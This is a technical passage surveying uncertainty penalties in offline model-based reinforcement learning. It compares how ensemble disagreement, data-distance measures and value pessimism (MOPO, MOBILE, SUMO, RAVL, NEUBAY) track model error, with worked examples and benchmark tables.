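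| Largest difference between means (MOReL) | 1.6 − 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total ensemble standard deviation | √(0.03 + 0.06) | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | KL divergence of one random network from the other two combined | 2.12, 0.20 or 2.14 |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance of the log-probabilities that the networks give to one sampled speed | 2.55 for a sample of 1.3; 62.5 for 1.6 |

The total ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance defined earlier. Here, 0.03 is the average of the predicted variances and 0.06 is the variance of the means.

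The last two measures depend on a random draw. If the leave-one-out divergence draws the first network, the other two combine into a normal distribution with mean 1.45 and standard deviation 0.25, and the divergence is

ln(0.25/0.1) + (0.1² + 0.45²)/(2 × 0.25²) − ½ = 2.12

Drawing the second network gives 0.20, so the same prediction can get a penalty ten times smaller by chance.

If all three networks predicted 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.01, none of the five measures would exceed 0.01, even if the robot was about to fall.

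### How well the measures track real errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared these measures with the model's true errors on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In their transfer test, they trained a model on one D4RL dataset and measured its errors on the other datasets for the same robot.

Their other test used data from policies that exploited the model. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They then loaded each imagined state and action from those policies' rollouts into MuJoCo and compared the simulator's next state with the model's.

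The table gives rank correlations between uncertainty and squared error. A value of 1 means ranking the predictions by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by squared error, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
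| Largest difference between means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The total ensemble standard deviation did best, but MOPO's and MOReL's measures were close behind. On HalfCheetah, all three were clearly worse on the data that exploitation produced, which is what a penalty has to deal with. Their linear correlations with the error were also lower than their rank correlations. For the total ensemble standard deviation on the exploitation data, the linear correlation was 0.52 and the rank correlation was 0.55, so a prediction with twice the uncertainty doesn't reliably have twice the error.

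Lu and colleagues also found that errors within a single rollout come in spikes, after which the model can return to accurate predictions, even though the median error rises with rollout length. To test whether the measures could detect these spikes, they labeled the largest 10% of errors as spikes. The total ensemble standard deviation ranked a random spike above a random ordinary step 90% of the time. It was worse at identifying the steps farthest from the recorded data, ranking them above other steps 79% of the time.

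An ensemble's members can agree on a prediction far from the data, and sometimes that prediction is accurate. In one Hopper rollout, the model made accurate predictions at states unlike any in the dataset and a bad prediction at a familiar one. An ensemble-based penalty could therefore be small for a brisk trot outside the dataset that the model predicts well, while a penalty based only on distance from the data would be large.

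### Ensemble size, rollout length and a 43% gain

The number of networks affects some measures more than others. Adding a network can raise but never lower the largest difference between means, so a penalty coefficient tuned for five networks may be too large for ten. The total ensemble standard deviation changes much less. Lu and colleagues found no ensemble size that was best for every robot, dataset and measure.

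They then ran MOPO on all 12 D4RL locomotion datasets with a single configuration of ten networks, the total ensemble standard deviation, rollouts of 20 steps instead of at most 5, and a λ adjusted automatically during training toward a fixed target for the penalty. The average score rose from 34.2 to 49.0, a gain of 43%, even though the original version used settings tuned for each dataset. Because all these changes were made at once, the gain can't be attributed to the better uncertainty measure alone.

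Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised the average to 65.2. On Hopper medium-expert, where MOPO had done worse than MBPO, which has no penalty, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. The best configuration there still used MOPO's measure, the largest predicted standard deviation, but with 12 networks, 43-step rollouts and a λ of about 39. MOPO's original failure on that dataset therefore had much to do with its settings.

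The audit also found differences between the published methods and their code. MOReL's code doesn't contain the HALT state described in the paper, and its penalty for unknown states appears quite different from the one in the paper. This is another reason not to attribute MOReL's lead over MOPO to its hard cutoff.

### Why the spread can be the wrong size

More recently, Singh (2026) tested in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* whether disagreement matches the size of the model's errors as well as their ranking. Singh used the five-member ensemble released with *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which uses disagreement to train policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The data were ten 20-second recordings of the robot.

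Over 100-step rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, and disagreement ranked the errors better than the number of steps did. But the ensemble's spread was far too small. Only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if the spread were the right size and the errors were normally distributed. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at the first step and 31 times as large over 100 steps.

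If the spread underestimates the error by a constant factor, a larger λ can make up for it, but not if the factor grows along the rollout. However, MOPO's penalty only has to cover the error added at each step, so a growing gap between the spread and the accumulated error isn't necessarily a fault in the penalty. The shortfall at the first step is more relevant, because it means the raw spread isn't an upper bound on the error even before errors accumulate.

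Singh found that the five members can't disagree much because they share most of one network, and 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. In similar ensembles that Singh trained, using fully separate networks cut the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8. Singh also found that the released code feeds the average prediction back to every member after each step, which stops their differences from building up. When each member continued from its own prediction instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

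The members' own predicted standard deviations were even less useful, at less than a thousandth of the error. The code trains each member on the squared error of a sample from its predicted distribution. For a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a true value y, this loss averages

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is lowest at σ = 0 whatever the error. The usual loss for probabilistic ensembles doesn't have this flaw.

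Singh multiplied the spread by a separate factor for each rollout length. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but at 100 steps only 84% were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. Very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, and a policy may gain the most from those. The study covers one robot with one gait, and Singh didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show how much the undersized spread would hurt a policy.

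### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement measures how much the networks differ, so it can't detect an error that they all make. One source of shared error is *model inadequacy*, where even the best model of the chosen type is wrong. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't fix an inadequate model.

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, fitted networks to 5,000 points on a wavy curve, y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. Large networks fitted the curve and disagreed outside the range of the data, as they should. Smaller networks couldn't follow all the waves, and their disagreement didn't show where they were wrong, even within that range.

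The variance a network predicts for its own output did reveal these errors, because it grows wherever the network fits the data poorly. This may explain why MOPO's measure does nearly as well as disagreement in deterministic simulators.

Abbas and colleagues then tested both signals on Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing up. The planner gave less weight to longer rollouts when their uncertainty was higher. With a model with only four hidden units, weighting by disagreement worked at first, but performance consistently collapsed later in training, presumably because the networks converged on similar wrong answers. Weighting by predicted variance kept working, and the agent learned faster than a model-free one. Throughout training, the two signals combined tracked the true error better than either did alone.

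Frauenknecht and colleagues defend disagreement as an indicator of model error, but only if the model has enough capacity. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the variance across an ensemble stays above some positive level away from the training data. Under those conditions, the ensemble members would not agree perfectly on the lurch, but their spread could still be many times too small.

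A larger network doesn't help if the model's input lacks information it needs to make predictions. In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024), an agent walks down a hallway and wins a prize if it arrives when a status light is at full brightness. The light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting it requires the last two readings, and the model gets only the current one. Two other lights come on when the agent has won.

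The best model that predicts averages gives each prize light a brightness of one third when the agent arrives, a value that never occurs. The critic doesn't score this as a win, so an agent planning with the model never learned to walk to the prize. With enough data, every network in an ensemble would predict the same one third, and their disagreement would vanish.

Predicted variance can fail here too. A model that samples outcomes turns each light on independently with probability 1/3, so it predicts a win 1/9 of the time with two prize lights and 1 in 59,049 times with ten. For a prize worth R, the predicted variance p(1 − p)R² drops from about 0.1R² to 0.00002R². It then gives almost no warning, although the task is otherwise the same and the model still lacks the same information.

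Talvitie and colleagues therefore proposed tracking the range of possible outcomes and ignoring their probabilities. Starting from a real state, the model predicts the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. It then repeats this for every state within those limits, over several steps. The uncertainty is the gap between the highest and lowest return those states allow. With hand-coded models, adding prize lights made no difference to this method, while the variance-based method did worse than an agent with no model.

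The method assumes that all variables can reach their extremes at once, and in a neural network the resulting overestimates compound from layer to layer. This makes the agent too cautious, so it uses the model less than it could.

Biased data cause shared errors as well. If the robot's speed sensor always reads 10% too high, every network learns the inflated speeds. Training each network on its own resampled version of the log doesn't help, because every version contains the same bias.

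### Image-based models that drift back to familiar states

Many robots and game-playing agents work from images. Their models usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Some methods, such as Liu and colleagues' method for excluding unreliable rollouts, use ensemble disagreement with latent states on the assumption that it works as it does with physical states.

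Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested that assumption on the type of model used by Dreamer, a family of image-based methods. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. For each task they trained the model five times, along with five extra networks that predicted the next latent state, and used the disagreement among these networks as the uncertainty estimate.

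They chose the ten states with the lowest uncertainty from each trained model's rollouts as familiar starting points, and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each. To measure the error, they trained a decoder to recover the robot's body position from the latent state, ran the same actions in the real simulator, and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's.

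From familiar starts, the error grew throughout the rollout while the uncertainty stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, the uncertainty was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, while the error kept growing. When the model received a new image at every step, its decoded positions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones, so a bad decoder can't explain the growth in error. A version of the model with discrete latent states gave similar results.

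Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor* effect. The model's transitions pull the rollout toward latent states that were common in training, whether or not the real robot would end up there. Suppose a camera-based model of the walking robot predicts the start of a lurch. A few steps later, the rollout may have drifted back to ordinary upright walking, on which all five networks agree. An uncertainty penalty would then apply to only a few steps, and the policy would collect the reward for walking for the rest of the rollout.

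The predicted rewards fit this account. In rollouts from 1,000 random states per trained model, they were systematically higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. A trained policy spends much of its time in high-reward states, so the familiar states tend to have high rewards.

Some of the fall in uncertainty is probably due to how the starting points were chosen, since states picked for their extreme uncertainty will usually lead to less extreme ones. That doesn't explain why the error kept growing. The evidence for the attractor comes mostly from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. They also didn't train a policy with a penalty.

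For contrast, they plotted a state-based ensemble on HalfCheetah. Its predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable instead of settling into familiar motion. They made only one such comparison and selected the rollout for its high uncertainty. The rank correlations from Lu and colleagues and from Singh are stronger evidence that disagreement rises with error in state-based models.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in another type of latent model. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error when behavior resembled that of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when actions were random. Imagined rollouts also moved toward the training data, but they did not show all the signs of an attractor that the researchers had specified in advance. Combining disagreement with a score for how close a situation was to the training data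 ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

### Searching the data for similar transitions

Another approach does without disagreement and checks each imagined transition against the log. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, join the state s, the action a and the predicted next state s′ into one list of numbers, find the most similar recorded transition, and set

u = log(1 + distance to that transition)

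A lurch gets a large distance because the log contains nothing like it, even if every network predicts that it will succeed. In a deterministic environment, the distance for a state-action pair in the log is never more than the error in the predicted next state. When the distance left out the predicted next state, its average rank correlation with the true error fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on six datasets.

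Qiao and colleagues tested their measure, SUMO, on 15 D4RL datasets, using 100-step rollouts from policies trained without a penalty. Its rank correlation with model error averaged 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the largest difference between ensemble members' means and 0.70 for the largest standard deviation predicted by any member. They didn't test the total ensemble standard deviation, which did best in Lu and colleagues' tests. SUMO also penalizes a brisk trot that is unlike the logged data, even when the model predicts it accurately.

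The search takes more computation as the dataset and the number of variables grow. For images, the pixel-by-pixel difference is also a poor measure of how similar two situations are. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that straight-line distances between latent states are unreliable too. They instead use the length of the shortest path between two latent states, measuring length by how much the predicted next state changes along the path.

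Replacing MOPO's uncertainty measure with SUMO raised MOPO's average score from 59.7 to 69.3 across the 15 datasets. But a measure that better matched the model's error didn't always produce a better policy. On Walker2d medium-replay, the rank correlation with the model's error was 0.88 for SUMO and 0.66 for MOPO's own measure, yet the score fell from 74.8 to 70.3 with SUMO. On HalfCheetah medium, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69, and the score fell from 73.1 to 68.9.

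## Do the penalties work because they correct model error?

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, the penalties often work for reasons other than correcting model error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the usual algorithm a perfect model, and its policies failed on five of nine datasets. They argue that short rollouts create a separate fault in the critic, which uncertainty penalties mostly suppress by accident. That could explain why a penalty that tracks model error more closely doesn't always produce a better policy. The argument is convincing for rollouts of a few steps, but model error is a serious problem again in long rollouts.

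### The same algorithm with a perfect model

MOPO and MOBILE both train on rollouts that start from recorded states and last a few steps. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the benchmark's own simulator, which gives the true dynamics, and kept the rest of the procedure. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so both methods' penalties fall to zero and the two become the same algorithm. The only difference from ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator is that rollouts stop after a few steps instead of running for a whole episode.

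If model error were the only obstacle, this algorithm should do at least as well as before. MOPO's main theorem even implies that the trained policy should be the best possible when there is no error and no penalty.

The table gives D4RL scores. The last two columns are for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
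|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
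| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

All three Walker2d scores fall below 8, and Hopper medium-expert drops from above the expert level to 6.1. HalfCheetah is largely spared. (Its two scores of 72.2 also have the same standard deviation, so they may come from a single set of runs.)

On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they tuned λ over values from 1 to 200.

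They interpret these results as a failure of every method that penalizes uncertainty about the dynamics. That is fair for MOPO and MOBILE, but less clearly so for MOReL, which used rollouts of up to 500 steps, according to Ni and colleagues. The experiment also doesn't cover COMBO or SUMO. COMBO's pessimism depends on how often a state-action pair appears in the data, and SUMO's depends on the pair's distance from the data, so both would remain even with a perfect model.

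### States whose values are never updated

The problem arises at the end of a rollout, where the critic has to bootstrap from its own estimate of the last state's value. Suppose a robot walks through four states in order, A, B, C and D, and gets a reward of 1 for every step. It can keep walking after D, so with γ = 0.99 the true value of every state is 100. Rollouts start from the logged states, A and B, and last two steps, so one goes from A to B to C and another from B to C to D.

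This gives three transitions to train on: A to B, B to C, and C to D. Training updates the values of A, B and C because each starts a transition. C was the last state of one rollout, but the other rollout continued from it. D only ends a transition, so its value goes into the target for C, but training never updates it directly.

Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach state*. With rollouts of k steps, this is a state that some policy can reach at step k but no policy can reach earlier. (If the dynamics are random, the definition allows a tiny probability of reaching it earlier.) A perfect model doesn't help, because any rollout that reaches D ends before the policy can try an action there.

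If the critic's value for D is wrong by ε, the value estimate for the state at step t of the rollout is wrong by γ^(k−t)ε. With γ = 0.99 and five-step rollouts, about 95% of the error reaches the starting state.

The error could go in either direction, but policy training picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so it steers toward D when the critic overrates D. The overestimate can also grow, because a neural network's values for similar states tend to move together. Suppose the network always values D 2% above C. Each update then gives

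new value of C = 1 + 0.99 × 1.02 × old value of C

Since 0.99 × 1.02 is slightly more than 1, the value grows without limit. Starting from the correct 100, it passes 3 million after 1,000 updates. If rollouts could continue from D, the rewards after D would bring its value back toward 100.

The same example shows how a modest uncertainty penalty could prevent this. D lies outside the data, so the step into it is likely to have a higher penalty than the others. With no penalty, the first update raises C from 100 to 101.98. With a penalty of 2 on the step into D, the first update lowers C to 99.98, and C keeps falling with each update, so the policy soon has no incentive to head for D. With a perfect model, the penalty is zero, so it doesn't stop C from growing.

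MBPO is less exposed to this fault when it collects new data. Once the robot has really been to D, rollouts can start there.

### How strong is the evidence?

Sims and colleagues also trained with a learned model and no penalty on Walker2d medium-expert, and the critic's values rose above 10¹⁰. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to justify values that large. The rewards in the model's rollouts averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. On HalfCheetah medium, they averaged 4.89 in the model and 5.01 under the true dynamics, and on Hopper medium-replay, they averaged 2.37 and 2.44. So false rewards can't have caused the critic's values to grow that large. But these rollouts lasted only a few steps from recorded states, where a learned model should be most accurate, so the averages don't show what the same model would predict over a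 whole episode.

A toy environment tests the mechanism more directly. A point moves around a plane, and each action is added to its position. The model is exact, but rollouts start in a central square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. Performance improved for the first 25 epochs of training. The policy then began to move toward untried states and actions, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

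Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, and the policy learned the task. They had corrected only 0.4% of the states used in training.

The evidence that existing penalties work by suppressing this fault is less direct. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the variance among several critics, which is high at edge-of-reach states. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. A penalty this weakly correlated with critic variance could still prevent value estimates from exploding, since a small penalty at the right states may be enough, but the correlations don't show that this is its main effect.

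### RAVL: pessimism about values instead of dynamics

RAVL, short for reach-aware value learning, leaves the model's rewards alone and trains several critics, usually 10. They all learn toward the same target:

target = r + γ × (lowest of the critics' values for the next state and action)

The critics have to agree at states whose values are updated in training. They can differ at edge-of-reach states, so taking the lowest value has a larger effect there. Suppose five critics value C at 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101, and D at 80, 95, 100, 120 and 140. The lowest value is 1 below the average for C and 27 below it for D. An extra loss term, taken from the model-free method EDAC, keeps the critics from becoming too similar. If all the critics still overestimate D, the minimum gives little protection, just as ensemble disagreement does not reveal errors that all the dynamics networks share.

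MOBILE also penalizes disagreement about value, but its disagreement comes from the dynamics networks and vanishes when the model is perfect, while RAVL's comes from the critics and remains. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored at least 76 on all nine datasets. However, Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of the diversity term for this test, for example raising it from 1 to 200 on Walker2d medium-expert. The penalized methods had no equivalent setting to tune, because a coefficient has no effect on a penalty of zero.

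With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 across the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark without penalizing model uncertainty. However, EDAC averages 76.0 without any model, so RAVL's critics may account for much of its score. The model helps most on HalfCheetah, where RAVL beats EDAC by 78.7 to 65.9 on the medium dataset and by 74.9 to 61.3 on medium-replay.

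The critics' training data plausibly explains RAVL's advantage there. EDAC's critics learn only from recorded actions, so they disagree about any action unlike those in the log, and EDAC avoids such actions. RAVL's critics learn from the policy's own actions in the model, so they disagree mainly about states at the edge of the rollouts. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the recorded behavior.

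Sims and colleagues also tested RAVL on V-D4RL, an image-based benchmark. It averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the method it modifies, but the difference was much smaller than the standard deviations. They kept an ordinary uncertainty penalty in these runs because it improved performance, so pessimism about values didn't make the dynamics penalty redundant here. They describe dynamics errors as a separate problem and say that edge-of-reach effects dominate on the main benchmarks because the learned models there are highly accurate.

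### How to tell the two faults apart

Both faults produce a policy that looks good in training and fails in reality. One more measurement separates them. Let v be the return that the critic predicts for the trained policy, η̂ the return that the policy earns over full episodes in the model, and η its real return. Then

v − η = (v − η̂) + (η̂ − η)

The first bracket is *value overestimation*, the amount by which the critic's predicted return exceeds what the policy earns in the model. The second is *exploitation of dynamics errors*, where the policy earns more in the model than in reality because the model's dynamics are inaccurate. If the critic predicts a return of 400 for a policy that earns 120 in the model and 20 in reality, value overestimation accounts for 280 of the 380 gap and dynamics errors account for the other 100.

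With the true dynamics, the second bracket is always zero, so model error can't explain the collapse Sims and colleagues found. The opposite case requires running full episodes in a learned model and scoring them by adding up rewards without a critic. Ha and Schmidhuber's game experiment comes close. They measured the policy's survival time in both the model and the real game, so the large gap between the two comes from the policy exploiting the model.

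A fuller experiment would train without a penalty in all four combinations of learned or true dynamics and short or full-length rollouts. The table above has no unpenalized result for a learned model with short rollouts. MBPO's scores from the original MOPO paper roughly fill this gap, although they come from older datasets and different code. On Walker2d medium-expert, MBPO scored 7.6 with a learned model and the unpenalized algorithm scored 7.7 with the true dynamics, so removing all the model error gained almost nothing.

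On HalfCheetah medium-expert, by contrast, the score rises from 9.7 with a learned model to 84.9 with the true dynamics. Some of that may be due to the newer code, but the increase still suggests that model error was a large part of the problem on this dataset and that penalties may have been correcting it.

### What happens with longer rollouts?

If short rollouts cause value overestimation, longer ones should reduce it, and Ni and colleagues found that they do in learned models without a penalty. But *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off, in which longer rollouts accumulate less bias from bootstrapping but more model error.

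*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended model rollouts to full episodes, which last up to 1,000 steps on D4RL. Its model can predict several steps ahead directly from one starting state and the actions taken since, so it feeds a prediction back in only once every few steps. With these rollouts, it achieved state-of-the-art results on D4RL and NeoRL. Policies trained in other dynamics models got worse when rollouts were this long, which Lin and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors.

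ADM-v2 still uses an uncertainty penalty, based on how much its predictions from different starting states vary. Ni and colleagues point to a sensitivity test in which long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt when it was weak. The test suggests that penalties also protect against model error, because if they only corrected values at the ends of short rollouts, they should matter less with full episodes, which leave few edge-of-reach states.

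Results from legged robots fit this too. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) fine-tunes walking policies in a learned model. Extending rollouts to 1,000 steps cut the success rate under low friction from 93.6% to 12.6%, which the paper attributes to accumulated model error. At the standard rollout length, a moderate uncertainty penalty raised the success rate by 16 percentage points. The paper attributes this gain to the penalty keeping the policy from exploiting uncertain regions, but success rates alone can't rule out that the penalty helped by correcting the critic.

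Short rollouts don't guarantee small model errors either. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO with one-step rollouts and continuing data collection on two MuJoCo benchmarks. MBPO outperformed SAC on six OpenAI Gym tasks. On 6 of 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, however, it never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned all six.

They measured the model's error as a percentage of the size of the true next state and reward. The error settled well below 25% on all the Gym tasks, but above 25% on the six failed tasks and above 100% on the hopper tasks among them. They tried remedies for value overestimation, model error and networks that lose their ability to keep learning, but none consistently closed the gap. D4RL's locomotion datasets come from Gym versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, so the accurate short rollouts that Sims and colleagues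 observed may not be typical of other tasks.

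## How much pessimism is too much?

Pessimism is too strong when it keeps a policy away from good actions only because the data don't cover them. On the D4RL locomotion datasets, Ni and colleagues found that a method with no penalty did about as well on average as the same method with a light penalty, and much better than with a heavy one. But some datasets need a penalty, and the right size varies between datasets. A user who can't test policies in the real environment has no reliable way to find the right size.

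### The arm that nobody pulled

Ni and colleagues illustrate the downside of pessimism with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains only pulls of the first lever, which gives a reward of 1 half the time.

They fitted an ensemble of reward models to these data. The models' predictions differed little for the first arm and about ten times as much for the second. With a large enough penalty on this disagreement, the trained policy always pulls the first arm, however high the second arm's reward is. They also trained an agent that has no penalty and remembers its results. At test time, it tries the second arm briefly and then settles on whichever arm looks better. Over 100 pulls, this agent collected slightly less reward than the penalized one when the second arm was worse, and clearly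 more when the second arm was better.

Suppose the ensemble has two models. The second arm gives a reward 90% of the time in the first model and 10% of the time in the second. Pulling the first arm 100 times gives 50 rewards on average. A policy that tries the second arm 10 times and then uses the better arm for the remaining 90 pulls gets about 90 rewards in the first model and 46 in the second.

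We now add a penalty with λ = 1.2. The standard deviation between the two models is 0.4 for the second arm, and we assume it is 0.04 for the first. In the favorable model, the penalty lowers the second arm's reward from 0.9 to 0.42 per pull and the first arm's from 0.5 to 0.45. The second arm now looks worse in both models, so testing it seems pointless.

### Worst case or average case?

The two agents in the bandit example pursue different objectives. Let η̂_m(π) be the return of policy π in model m. The pessimistic objective is the one that RAMBO approximates and uncertainty penalties soften:

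maximize over policies the minimum over plausible models of η̂_m(π)

The Bayesian objective is

maximize over policies the average over plausible models of η̂_m(π)

where each model counts in proportion to its probability given the data. In practice, Ni and colleagues give every network in the ensemble the same weight. In the two-model example, the pessimistic objective prefers the first arm, because its worst case is 50 and the testing policy's is 46. The Bayesian objective prefers to test, because the average is then 68.

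An average can't be lower than the minimum, so the Bayesian objective is never the more pessimistic of the two. But it no longer gives a lower bound on real performance. The testing policy scores 68 under this objective but earns 46 if the second arm is bad. That is only 4 less than the first arm would have earned, which is acceptable at a slot machine, but a robot that tests a lurching movement may break. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

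Like a penalty on disagreement, the average can't correct an error that every network makes.

### NEUBAY: long rollouts and no penalty

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, applies the average-case objective to simulated robots:

1. Train 100 networks on the dataset, compared with MOPO's seven.
2. Pick a recorded state, together with the history that led to it. Draw one network at random and keep it for the whole rollout.
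3. Let the policy act in that network's predictions, with no penalty on the reward. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory of the episode so far.
4. End the rollout when the episode ends, or when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the largest value found anywhere in the dataset.
5. Train the policy and the critic on a mixture of imagined and recorded data.

MBPO draws a new network at every step. Using the same network throughout a rollout makes the rollout follow one hypothesis about the dynamics, so the policy can learn to infer from the early steps which hypothesis applies and act accordingly.

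In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. To keep predictions from exploding over rollouts this long, each network rescales its internal features to a fixed length before it predicts the change in state. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the start grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Without the rescaling, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests. The predictions can still be wrong with it, but they stay within a range where the cutoff on disagreement can catch the worst ones.

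NEUBAY still has some conservative features. It uses REDQ, which trains several critics and takes the lowest estimate from a random few. Ni and colleagues don't count this as pessimism because it is a general remedy for overestimated values. Replacing REDQ with SAC lowered the average D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to about 70. Ni and colleagues also describe training on a large share of recorded data as a softened regularizer that limits reliance on the model.

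### Putting the penalty back

To see what a penalty would add, Ni and colleagues subtracted

λ × (disagreement / average disagreement in the dataset)

from each imagined reward and left everything else unchanged. At a typical recorded state, λ = 1 therefore takes 1 off the reward. The table gives average scores. It leaves out the Adroit (robot hand) and AntMaze tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

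| λ | D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | Adroit (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

A light penalty looks harmless in the first column only because one large gain offset the losses in the average. At λ = 0.2, the score on Hopper medium rose from 54.2 to 105.8, while the other 11 scores fell by an average of 4.4 points. Walker2d medium dropped from 106.4 to 77.9.

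Scores also rose a lot on two other datasets, each at a different λ. On Hopper random, the score rose from 24.5 to 48.2 at λ = 0.04, but some of that gain may be luck, because the unpenalized score varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 28.5). On pen-human, where a robot hand learns from human demonstrations to turn a pen, the score rose from 20.8 to 35.9 at λ = 1. Heavy penalties did the most harm where the recorded behavior was poor, which is consistent with the bandit example. They significantly worsened results on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets and had little effect on the medium-expert ones.

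Picking the best of the five values for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average of 86.8, higher than any method in Ni and colleagues' comparison. Nearly all of the gain over 80.1 would come from the two Hopper datasets, and picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the benefit. But the experiment is biased against the penalty, because it reused settings that Ni and colleagues had tuned with λ at 0.

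On AntMaze, even the smallest penalty ruined performance. The scale of the rewards may explain this. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.04 per step can outweigh it, because the penalty adds up to 4 over an effective horizon of 100 steps. A policy that stays in familiar states and incurs less penalty can then score higher than one that reaches the goal.

### Stopping sooner makes it worse

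A lower cutoff on disagreement sounds like more caution, since it keeps rollouts closer to the data. In NEUBAY it had the opposite effect:

| Rollout ends when disagreement passes | Average D4RL locomotion score |
|---|---|
| the dataset's maximum | 80.1 |
| its 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| its 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| its 90th percentile | 22.5 |

The 90th percentile produces rollouts of roughly 1 to 10 steps, about the length that penalized methods use. Without a penalty, the critic's values at the ends of these rollouts far exceeded what the policies earned, the same problem that Sims and colleagues traced to edge-of-reach states. Longer rollouts reduce this problem because, with γ = 0.99, only 8% of an error in the last state's value reaches the starting state after 250 steps, compared with 95% after 5.

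Fixed rollout lengths gave the same pattern, with averages of about 71 for 256 steps, 25 for 10 steps and 15 for 3. So the cutoff on disagreement adds about 9 points over long rollouts alone, and a method that drops its penalty but keeps short rollouts will probably fail.

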